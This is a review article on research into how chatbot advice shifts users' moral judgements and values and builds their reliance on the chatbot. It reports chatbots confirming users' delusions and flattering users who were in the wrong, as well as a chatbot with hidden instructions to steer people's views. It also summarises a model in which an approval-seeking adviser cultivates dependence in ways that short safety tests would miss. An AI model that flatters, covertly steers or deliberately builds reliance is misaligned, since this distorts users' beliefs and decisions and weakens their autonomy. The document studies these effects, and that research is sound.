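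By the third round, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, but the people who had used chatbots had not fully returned to their starting point. Roughly a third of the narrowing came from a rise of 0.11 points in the control group's scores, and the rest came from a fall of 0.20 to 0.27 points in the chatbot groups' scores. On the researchers' measure of movement around the circle, the chatbot groups were still about 60% as far from their starting point as they had been straight after the conversation. Writing advice on such dilemmas, or answering the questionnaire repeatedly, may push people slightly towards personal focus even without a conversation. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a remaining effect of 0.2 points.

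### What caused the shift, and whether users could tell

Three different chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction, so the cause is probably something the chatbots share. Rahman and colleagues suggest it is the tilt towards Western, individualist values that earlier audits found in the output of commercial models. This would fit the results, but they didn't test whether the chatbots' replies gave more attention to careers and independence than to family.

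The conversation itself may also explain the shift. People with a chatbot typically spent 3.7 minutes longer on the second round than the control group, had to put their thoughts into words, and may have met considerations that the fixed text left out. Ten minutes of talking with a friend might have had the same effect, but no group talked to a person. The design does show that reading AI-written considerations wasn't enough to produce the shift.

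Participants' impressions of the chatbot did not reliably predict how much their views shifted. Their ratings of its likeability, intelligence, trustworthiness and other qualities together explained 7.5% of the variation in the shift, which could be due to chance. A modest link remains possible, but a user who liked the chatbot had no good reason to think it had influenced her more than it influenced someone who disliked it.

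In their advice, participants also used more of the words and ideas from their own chatbot's replies than from another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But neither the advice nor the rankings of values became noticeably more similar across participants. People with different values can all move slightly in the same direction and remain as different from one another as before, so looking only for growing similarity would have missed the influence.

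### Moral advice with a direction

Chatbots that take a side have been easier to study. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each participant one of six such answers before asking them to judge a version of the trolley problem. In this problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone, depending on the version, diverts it towards one person or pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

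People's judgements followed whichever answer they read. In the bridge version, the advice even changed which side the majority took. Attributing the answer to ChatGPT rather than to an unnamed moral adviser made almost no difference.

80% of participants said they would have reached the same judgement without the advice. That could be true of most of them, because many people who read an argument for the sacrifice would have favoured it anyway. But the judgements participants said they would have made without advice also depended on which answer they had read. This is better evidence of unnoticed influence, because the researchers assigned the answers at random, so the groups' judgements without advice should have been about the same. Participants suspected influence on others more often than on themselves, with only 67% saying that the other participants would have reached the same judgement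 without the advice.

The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. They presumably read more carefully than the rest, so the effect on casual readers may be smaller. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), a follow-up with 1,925 participants, found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions much as an expert's did, but that some decisions were harder to influence, especially those based on negative emotions.

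### Judgements two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot's effects on moral judgements last. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral they found eight acts, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler, on a scale from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and had hidden instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each act again straight afterwards, and 47 of them rated the acts again about two weeks later.

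| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encouraged a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot encouraged a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings also tend to move that way through regression to the mean. The averages for the neutral conversations can hide this drift, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore also compared the discussed acts with acts that had started on the same side of the scale but that the chatbot hadn't discussed. Straight after the conversations, only the ratings of the discussed acts had changed, so regression can't explain the immediate effect.

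The comparison gives less support to the claim that the effect lasted. Over the next two weeks, high ratings of acts the chatbot had not discussed fell significantly, while ratings of acts it had made people more lenient about stayed roughly level. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect persisted, but it also means that the two sets of ratings moved closer together, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap remained. The shift towards strictness was about three times as large as the immediate shift towards leniency and is more likely to have lasted, although it comes from only 26 people.

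Even the immediate effect may not have come from the chatbot's hidden goal. Any careful discussion of an act might moderate an extreme opinion of it, by raising excuses for the act with people who had judged it harshly and possible harms with people who had judged it leniently. The chatbot never tried to make a rating more extreme, and no group had a balanced discussion of the same acts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of steering from the effect of reflection.

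The paper's title refers to moral values, but the participants rated the same eight acts each time. They could have remembered a particular argument about the teacher and the ruler without changing their view of authority or harm. A change in values should also affect how people judge acts they haven't discussed, but nobody tested this. The participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and those ratings changed less consistently. When the chatbot had encouraged leniency, people saw the acts as less immoral but did not want significantly milder punishments.

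Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the influence. Those ratings are indirect evidence, since people can like someone even when they notice that person is trying to persuade them.

### Real donations and chatbots that disagree

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no change in how much real money people chose to donate. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including those who acted as advisers.

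People found the chatbot much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers (*d* between 0.9 and 1.0). Yet there were no statistically significant differences in average donations between participants who talked to the chatbot (£25.80), those who talked to a person (£28.30) and those who had no advice (£30.40). Participants with an adviser had stated a provisional amount before the conversation, and most ended up close to it.

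This result counts against the idea that any conversation with a trusted chatbot changes what people do, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot had no effect. The data were only 2.4 times as likely if donations didn't differ between the chatbot and no advice as if they did, which is weak evidence. The reported statistics give a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less with the chatbot to £1 more. A shift towards personal focus like the one Rahman and colleagues measured would predict smaller donations, and the average was lower with the chatbot, but chance could easily explain that.

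The chatbot also gave people little reason to change their minds. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and almost never challenged them. This tendency to agree with the user, called sycophancy, may have kept the chatbot from shifting people's priorities towards its own.

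In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that AI that agreed with and flattered people made them less willing to repair conflicts with others. The researchers measured what people said they were willing to do, whereas Maier and colleagues measured a decision about money that participants could actually receive.

The evidence on chatbots that disagree with their users is mixed. A University of Michigan study from September 2026 found that people discounted chatbots that disagreed with them. If people generally do this, chatbots will reinforce a user's priorities more easily than they overturn them.

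*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports the opposite tendency. Participants talked with a partner who argued against their view on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed the partner was a chatbot and others believed it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants had described AI as hard to persuade, often because they thought it had no real opinions or only fixed ones, so there seemed little point in arguing with it.

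People may defend a moral conviction against a machine more stubbornly than their choice of when to exercise, which few care much about. Tomaino's result also shows only that people were more open to a supposed AI than to a supposed human, so they could still have given the AI's objections too little weight.

### Whether short shifts could add up

No experiment has yet shown that talking to chatbots permanently changes people's values. After one more task, the shift in value priorities had mostly disappeared relative to the control group. The changes that may have lasted two weeks were in people's judgements of particular acts rather than in their values. Repeated temporary shifts might still add up to a lasting change, but this is a hypothesis.

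Suppose each conversation moves a person's priorities by *s* in the same direction, and a fraction *r* of any earlier shift remains when the next conversation begins. After many conversations, the total shift approaches

*s* + *sr* + *sr*² + … = *s*/(1 − *r*).

With *s* at 0.4 points, roughly what Rahman and colleagues measured, the total would level off at 0.44 if a tenth of each shift remained and at 0.8 if half did. Their third round suggests that *r* is close to zero, since little of the difference from the control group remained after several minutes. If so, the effects of even daily conversations would hardly add up. But the experiment was too small to rule out a larger *r*, and *s* could change too. People might respond less as they get used to the chatbot's emphasis, or more when the dilemma is their own.

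Short exercises can affect people's reported values for longer than this. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise that was designed to make people care more about others and still had detectable effects four weeks later. Unlike the chatbots, that exercise deliberately targeted a particular value.

A temporary shift could also have lasting effects if someone makes a major decision before it fades. If the woman with the job offer gives her career more weight for an hour after talking to a chatbot, and signs the contract in that time, she will already have committed to moving to another city when her priorities return to normal. Over the following years, new colleagues and fewer visits to her parents could gradually change what she cares about. Nobody has followed chatbot users long enough to know whether this happens.

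## Personal advice in everyday chatbot use

In the experiments on moral judgements and donations, researchers decided what people discussed with a chatbot. In everyday use, people bring their own problems with partners, health or work, and they can keep asking for advice for years. Records of these conversations show what people ask and how chatbots answer, but rarely what happens afterwards.

### Warning signs in 1.5 million conversations

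In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three co-authors analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentic to their values, or their actions don't fit their values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is poor scrubland when endangered species live there. It might pressure them, without their noticing, to put economic needs above the environment. Or they might submit a public comment that the chatbot drafted because they are short of time, even though it doesn't express their position.

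A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for these harms, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. The two upper levels look roughly like this:

| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| distorted beliefs | Claude validates a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| distorted value judgements | the user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | the user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
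| distorted actions | the user hands over some significant decisions | the user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

For value judgements and actions, the rating depends mainly on how much the user delegates to Claude, so a conversation can get a high rating even if Claude's advice suited the user perfectly.

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations instead of people. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest and summarised groups of similar conversations. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases. The models made some obvious mistakes, such as flagging conversations for users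 treating Claude as a master when those users had told Claude to call them "Master".

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was rare, appearing in about 1 conversation in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower still, though above 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Rates were also higher among users who were in distress, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it.

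The false beliefs usually began as the user's own suspicions, which Claude then confirmed, for example by answering "CONFIRMED" when users said that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. In conversations about value judgements, users typically asked whether they or their partner were in the wrong, and Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". In conversations about actions, Claude wrote complete messages to partners and family members, which users seem to have sent unchanged. Users rarely challenged Claude's responses.

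### Regretted actions but no detected change of values

Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the harm had occurred. Beliefs appeared distorted in about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%), and actions in about 270 (0.018%). Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of theories that Claude had validated, and most of them still believed the theories. Others had sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

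Sharma and colleagues detected no case of a distorted value judgement in this sample, but their method was unlikely to find one because it relied on users recognising the harm and saying so in the same conversation. A man who leaves his partner on Claude's advice and regrets it a year later will probably tell a friend rather than Claude. If the advice has changed his values, he may never regret it, because he will judge the break-up by his new values. They compare this with people who "lose themselves" in a relationship and realise it only years later.

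A single conversation also doesn't show what the person cared about earlier, which someone would need to know to detect a shift in values. By contrast, researchers can compare a belief with the facts, and a sender can say that a message didn't express what they meant.

The classifier seems to have flagged some distorted value judgements in a separate set of user-rated conversations, since the paper compares the approval rate of the flagged conversations with the average. However, the paper's main text describes none of these judgements, so there is still no confirmed case.

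### Asking a chatbot to decide

Chat histories that cover several years can at least show whether people change how they ask for advice. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, collected such histories and counted how often people used a chatbot as an "oracle", by asking it for a judgement or decision on a subjective personal question. They distinguish four oracle roles and pair each with a role that leaves the judgement to the user. Here is their scheme, applied to the woman with the job offer:

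| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Are my parents hurt that I might leave?" | Contextualizer: "What could explain why my parents have gone quiet?" |
| Judging what is right | Evaluator: "Is it selfish to go?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see this?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I take the job?" | Strategist: "How could I compare my options?" |
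| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write to my parents that I'm moving." | Editor: "Make my letter to them warmer." |

The histories came from 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters, and contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. An AI model sorted the messages into the eight roles or none, and the donors shared only these labels, not the text. In a test with nine possible answers, two human annotators agreed with the model 72% and 74% of the time. The donors may be unusual, since most of the 139 people who qualified for the study didn't complete it.

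For a given person, the odds that a personal question was an oracle request rose by about 40% a year, so someone whose personal questions were oracle requests 50% of the time would reach about 58% a year later. People asked more often for decisions and interpretations, and less often for help with strategy.

Oracle requests did not grow significantly as a share of the donors' messages, partly because the donors asked for less ghost-writing. The share did rise when Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues excluded the writing roles. The total number of messages doubled each year, so the number of oracle requests per person slightly more than doubled. People may have come to trust chatbots more as the chatbots improved, or reliance may reinforce itself as people return for more of the answers they like. The second process can be modelled mathematically.

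In a larger public collection of ChatGPT conversations, from April 2023 to May 2024, the overall share of oracle requests did not change significantly. This collection covers a much shorter period, and different people contributed in different months, so it could easily fail to show a gradual change within individuals.

The form of a question is also weak evidence of deference. People can ask a friend "Should I take the job?" and then ignore the answer. In two public datasets, more than 90% of questions about understanding people or judging conduct were in oracle form, but this may reflect how people ordinarily phrase questions in English as much as a wish to hand over judgement. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure what users did with the answers.

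But the researchers found that people ask an AI for verdicts more often than they ask a stranger. In an experiment, 520 people discussed an upcoming decision with a partner labelled as either an AI or another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the supposed AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. All the partners were really language models, but those labelled as human were told to act human, so their replies may explain part of the gap. The gap already appeared in participants' second message, after only one reply.

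### Users who didn't know how they used it

Before seeing the analysis of their histories, the donors ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most common uses, the donor ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles. Poor memory alone would have affected both kinds of role about equally, so donors seem to have underestimated their oracle use in particular.

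Of the 52, 35 expressed surprise at the results, which suggests that many hadn't known how they were using the chatbot. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Another asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Some may also have preferred the more flattering description, since the study called the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and the second sounds better.

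Nineteen donors said they intended to use AI less as an oracle, although nobody checked whether they did. About half of the donors (25) thought they used AI about the right amount, 23 thought they used it too much and four too little. When asked how an AI should answer personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance of direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help with thinking and six towards direction.

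### What people do with the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a randomized trial with 2,302 adults from a broadly representative British sample. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies or interests. Weeks later, the researchers asked participants what they had done since the conversation.

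Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. The stakes made little difference, with more than 60% of people following even the highest-stakes advice. An AI model had rated the stakes by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice. People followed advice slightly more often when the chatbot had access to personal details about them (77.7%, compared with 73.6% without).

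Luettgau and colleagues worry that people were no more cautious when more was at stake, but most of the advice was probably sensible. The researchers trained a filter to replace potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, and it replaced only about 0.09% of replies. People have good reason to follow sensible advice on a serious problem. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. The danger is more likely to come from bad advice that sounds well justified, and Luettgau and colleagues designed their trial to keep bad advice away from participants.

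The trial also had no human advisers, so it doesn't show that people follow a chatbot more readily than a friend. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have exaggerated it to seem cooperative.

The advice had no measurable effect on well-being in the longer run. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up, the two groups no longer differed, and well-being in both had roughly returned to its starting level. People who had followed the advice felt better than those who hadn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who were ready to make a change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

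The averages could hide harm to a few individuals, so Luettgau and colleagues also counted the people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety clearly worsened. The rate was about 6% to 8% in every group. This is reassuring about one short conversation with a filtered chatbot, but it doesn't show whether months of use are safe for someone in a crisis.

The trial also doesn't show that the advice was useless. A tip about a job application or a sore knee can solve a problem without changing someone's score on a questionnaire about sleep, mood and social life. Because every participant talked to a chatbot, it also can't show how they would have fared without one.

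### Advice that takes the user's side

The filter in the British trial checked for harmful advice, but a chatbot can also mislead users by agreeing too readily. In a study of sycophancy published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues distinguish agreement with a factual claim from "social sycophancy", in which a chatbot affirms the user's actions or self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts the statement but still flatters the person.

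Researchers gave 11 language models several kinds of personal question. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions considerably more often than human advisers, who did so in 39% of their clear answers. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature on a document.

Another 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the community had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, yet the models sided with that person 51% of the time. The Decoder quotes an example in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top Reddit reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

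The choice of cases exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The researchers selected posts that the community had condemned, so any disagreement made the models look more lenient than people. Still, an adviser that excuses half the people nearly everyone else blames is not much use to someone who wants an honest opinion. The models were current in 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to find out how such answers affect people. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot set up to respond in one of these two ways.

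After the conversations about real conflicts, people whose chatbot had approved rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot had disapproved. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger for imagined conflicts. In letters to the other person, 75% of those whose chatbot had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had approved.

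One possible reason is that the approving replies mentioned the other person less often and gave less attention to their point of view. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants who believed an AI had written the reply rated it lower than those who believed a human had written it, but the reply affected both groups' judgement about equally.

The experiments had no neutral group because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may come from disapproving replies making people more willing to apologise, rather than approving replies making them less willing. Some participants may also have been in the right in their real conflicts, and so justified in feeling more certain.

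As in the experiments on moral judgements, the results concern particular cases, not lasting values. In the terms of *Who's in Charge?*, a user has a distorted belief if a chatbot wrongly assures them that a quarrel was the other person's fault, and refusing to apologise may then be an action that doesn't fit their values.

Chatbots that challenge users may encourage them to ask for verdicts as much as sycophantic ones do. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues also analysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people used a chatbot that was sycophantic, challenging or balanced. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Flattery can't be the whole reason for the difference, since the challenging chatbot had the same effect. Both it and the sycophantic chatbot may have led users to ask who was right.

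### How training on approval can favour flattery

Participants in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments rated the approving replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. People who had read approving replies or chatted with an approving AI were also about 13% more willing to return to the AI with similar questions. Some described it as "objective" or "honest", although it had only repeated their own view.

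Developers train chatbots partly on what people like. People compare or rate answers, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B with probability *p*. In the standard mathematical description of this training, the odds that the chatbot gives A instead of B are multiplied by

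[*p*/(1 − *p*)]^(1/β),

where β controls how closely the chatbot must stay to its earlier behaviour. A smaller β allows more change.

Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 198 people to choose between ordinary replies that gave a verdict and replies from models retrained to leave the judgement to the user. People preferred the verdict 54% of the time, which gives a realistic value for *p*. With β at 0.1, this preference multiplies the odds of a verdict by (0.54/0.46)¹⁰, or about 5. A chatbot that used to give verdicts half the time would then give them about 83% of the time, even though nearly half of the raters' choices favoured the replies without one.

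The outcome also depends on what the developer asks. When asked which reply would better help people develop their own interpretation, raters chose the less directive one 53% of the time. This was not significantly different from an even split, but it was clearly more often than with the earlier question.

Ratings from everyday use fit this concern. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions got a thumbs up more often than average, whatever the subject. Users gave a thumbs up less often than average when they had come to regret an action, but more often when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. These ratings don't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious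 answer.

In practice, training combines user approval with other signals, such as written principles for the model's behaviour. To see what one of Anthropic's preference models would reward, the researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each and had the preference model choose the best from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering replies among those it chose changed little as the sets grew, so the preference model neither amplified nor corrected the tendency that appears in users' ratings.

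The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before the sharp increase, but the rise continued over several months, so the release can't fully explain it. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

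Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given people fewer technical failures to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the trend to any one cause.

Not all commercial incentives favour flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce flattery because it brings users back, but they also cite a BBC report that OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 because it was too sycophantic. Users object to obvious flattery but are less likely to object to a plausible assurance that they were right.

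### Good reasons to ask

Sharma and colleagues found no cause for concern in most everyday conversations. Even among those about relationships and lifestyle, about 92% had at most mild potential for harm. Their classifier did not rate benefits, so a conversation that helped someone leave a violent partner or understand a diagnosis would count only as unflagged.

People may also have good reasons to hand over a decision, and Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not in itself disempowering. One chat-history donor described letting AI make decisions during stressful periods and going back to their own judgement once life returned to normal. That could be a sensible way to save effort, if the advice suits the person and they do start deciding for themselves again.

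Some users have nobody else to ask for advice, and so nobody to point out when the chatbot is wrong. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence on Claude, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. Chatbot advice can also be better than what strangers offer online. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies with 210 participants, in which experts compared AI answers to questions about well-being with the most popular answers on Reddit. The experts ranked the AI answers higher overall and rated them as warmer and more effective, but they did not assess what happened to people who followed the advice.

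Many people also can't afford a financial adviser. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research in which people wrote their own questions about saving and investing, and researchers simulated a lifetime of following the answers. Following the advice would bring most people's finances closer to what standard economic models recommend, although the advice was poor at dealing with sudden changes in income. According to Stanford GSB's report on the same research, about 40% of the people who wrote questions had less than $10,000 in savings, and most of the simulated users over 30 built up meaningful savings.

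The answers also raised concerns that users had not mentioned. Only 6% of users brought up having cash readily available, but 83% of the answers did. This would help someone who had never thought about an emergency fund. But it would also push a mother towards caution when she had decided to spend more on her children while they were young, and she might mistake the advice for a neutral fact about good financial planning.

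## A mathematical model of reliance that grows with use

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) models how relying on an AI adviser can lead people to rely on it more. The paper responds to boxing, an old proposal to make a powerful AI safe by allowing it only to answer questions. Oberman objects that people may follow more and more of the AI's answers over time, even though their freedom to ignore each one makes such a system seem harmless.

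### The update rule

Reliance in this model means the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. If it is 0.10, the person does what the adviser recommends a tenth of the time and what they would have done anyway the rest of the time. After each round of advice, reliance changes by this rule:

next reliance = (1 − decay) × reliance + cultivation × (1 − reliance)

Decay is the fraction of reliance that fades each round. Cultivation is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance, for example through flattery. Cultivation acts only on the behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so growth slows as reliance rises.

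Suppose reliance starts at 0.10, with cultivation of 0.10 and decay of 0.02. After one round it is 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.188, and after two it is 0.98 × 0.188 + 0.10 × 0.812 = 0.265. It reaches 0.80 after 25 rounds and levels off at cultivation/(cultivation + decay), or about 0.83, where growth and decay balance. If the adviser stops cultivating, reliance takes about 34 rounds to halve, so falling from 0.80 back to 0.10 takes 103 rounds.

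The numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured cultivation or decay in real users. The final level of reliance depends on the ratio between the two. It would be 0.5 if they were equal, and about 0.09 if decay were ten times as strong as cultivation.

Oberman gives the everyday example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone. The driver still wants to reach the same places but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

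### What the person can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's control by the value they could guarantee through their own plan even if the adviser sent the worst possible messages. In the paper's smallest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task they value, worth 1, and an easy one worth 0. Without advice, they always choose the hard task. If the adviser recommends the easy one and reliance is 0.83, they do the hard task in 17% of rounds, so the value they can guarantee falls from 1 to 0.17 per round.

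Oberman proves that more reliance never raises this guarantee and can lower it. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, including carrying on as before. Without this assumption, more reliance could weaken the adviser. For example, if the adviser's goal were for the person to do the hard task but it could only recommend the easy one, ignoring its advice would serve that goal better. The assumption is reasonable for chatbots because they can write almost anything.

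Even a little reliance can cause large losses when mistakes have lasting effects. If the person looks about ten rounds ahead and the advice controls 5% of their behaviour, in the worst case they could lose up to half of what they might have achieved, because one bad step can spoil later rounds.

The guarantee falls even if the adviser is benign. An adviser that always recommended what the person would have done anyway would do them no harm, but they would have little protection if its recommendations changed. Oberman borrows this standard from the republican idea of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit developed. On this view, a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does.

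Someone who rejects that view could reasonably deny that relying on a good adviser is a loss. Philosophers who defend deference also expect people to judge how reliable the adviser is and to stop following it if it gets worse. People in the model can't do this, because their reliance depends only on the adviser's messages and on decay. The guarantee is therefore a better description of people who have stopped checking the adviser's reliability than of people who still check it.

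### When building reliance pays

Oberman also uses the model to examine when an adviser that seeks approval would gain from building reliance. Each round, the adviser can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance. The less useful answer lowers approval somewhat at first, but Oberman assumes that reliant users question later answers less and rate them higher. Ratings of conversations with Claude give this some support, since users rated exchanges that could encourage dependence positively more often than average.

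In the paper's main example, a cultivating message costs 0.1 units of approval. Sent when reliance is zero, it raises reliance, and therefore approval in each later round, by 0.01. The adviser values approval in the next round at 95% of approval now, and reliance doesn't decay during a session. In a session of 15 rounds, a cultivating message in the first round brings extra approval in the other 14:

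0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

With 15 rounds, the gain from cultivating is slightly less than the cost, so the adviser's best strategy is never to cultivate. With 16 rounds, the gain rises to about 0.102, which exceeds the cost, and the best strategy is to cultivate.

The same adviser with the same reward can behave differently depending on how long the relationship lasts, so a safety test that used only short conversations could miss this difference. This result matters more than the exact threshold, which would move from sixteen rounds to twenty if the decay were 2% per round.

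If the relationship had no set end, this adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds, until it reached about 47%, and then only answer, because each further message would add too little reliance to be worth sending. An adviser that valued the next round at 99% of the current one would keep building reliance until it reached about 90%. An adviser that has stopped building reliance may therefore already have as much as it can use to its advantage.

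It is unclear how far this applies to current chatbots. Training that rewards only single replies does little to favor behavior that lowers approval now but raises it later. But a developer who kept whichever version brought back the most users would be selecting for long-term reliance, even if the model did no planning.

### Caps and resets

Oberman shows that a safety check at launch can't limit the eventual loss. No message can change more of a person's behaviour than the share that already follows the advice, so a test that checks whether each message's influence stays within that share will pass every message, even though the share can keep growing.

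A cap would limit reliance throughout the relationship, and so limit how far the person's guarantee can fall. But it wouldn't reverse harm that had already happened. Suppose reliance is capped at 5% and the adviser recommends the same irreversible mistake every round. The person has a 49% chance of avoiding it for 14 rounds, but only an 8% chance of avoiding it for 50. For the woman with the job offer, selling her home near her parents might be such a mistake. The adviser may also still have a reason to build reliance up to the cap. And someone would have to measure and control how much of a person's behaviour follows advice, which is much harder than changing a software setting.

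A reset would return reliance to zero after a fixed number of rounds. If sessions were short enough, the adviser would no longer gain from cultivating reliance. But reliance could still rise quickly within a session if the adviser cultivated it for some other reason. With cultivation of 0.10 and no decay, it would reach 77% by the fifteenth round. A reset also doesn't undo past mistakes. Both safeguards have drawbacks, because a cap limits helpful influence and a reset discards memory that may be useful.

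Deleting a chatbot's memory doesn't undo the changes in its user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people in which the chatbots retained nothing from earlier conversations. People with a flattering or neutral chatbot still felt slightly more understood by it as the weeks passed. Undoing such changes would require changing the person's habits, perhaps through a break from the chatbot.

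### Whether reliance really grows this way

Some evidence suggests that using AI makes people more willing to use it again. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, but the researchers assigned their partner at random. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had wanted a person. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily chats shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. This fits the model's assumption that some messages build reliance more than others.

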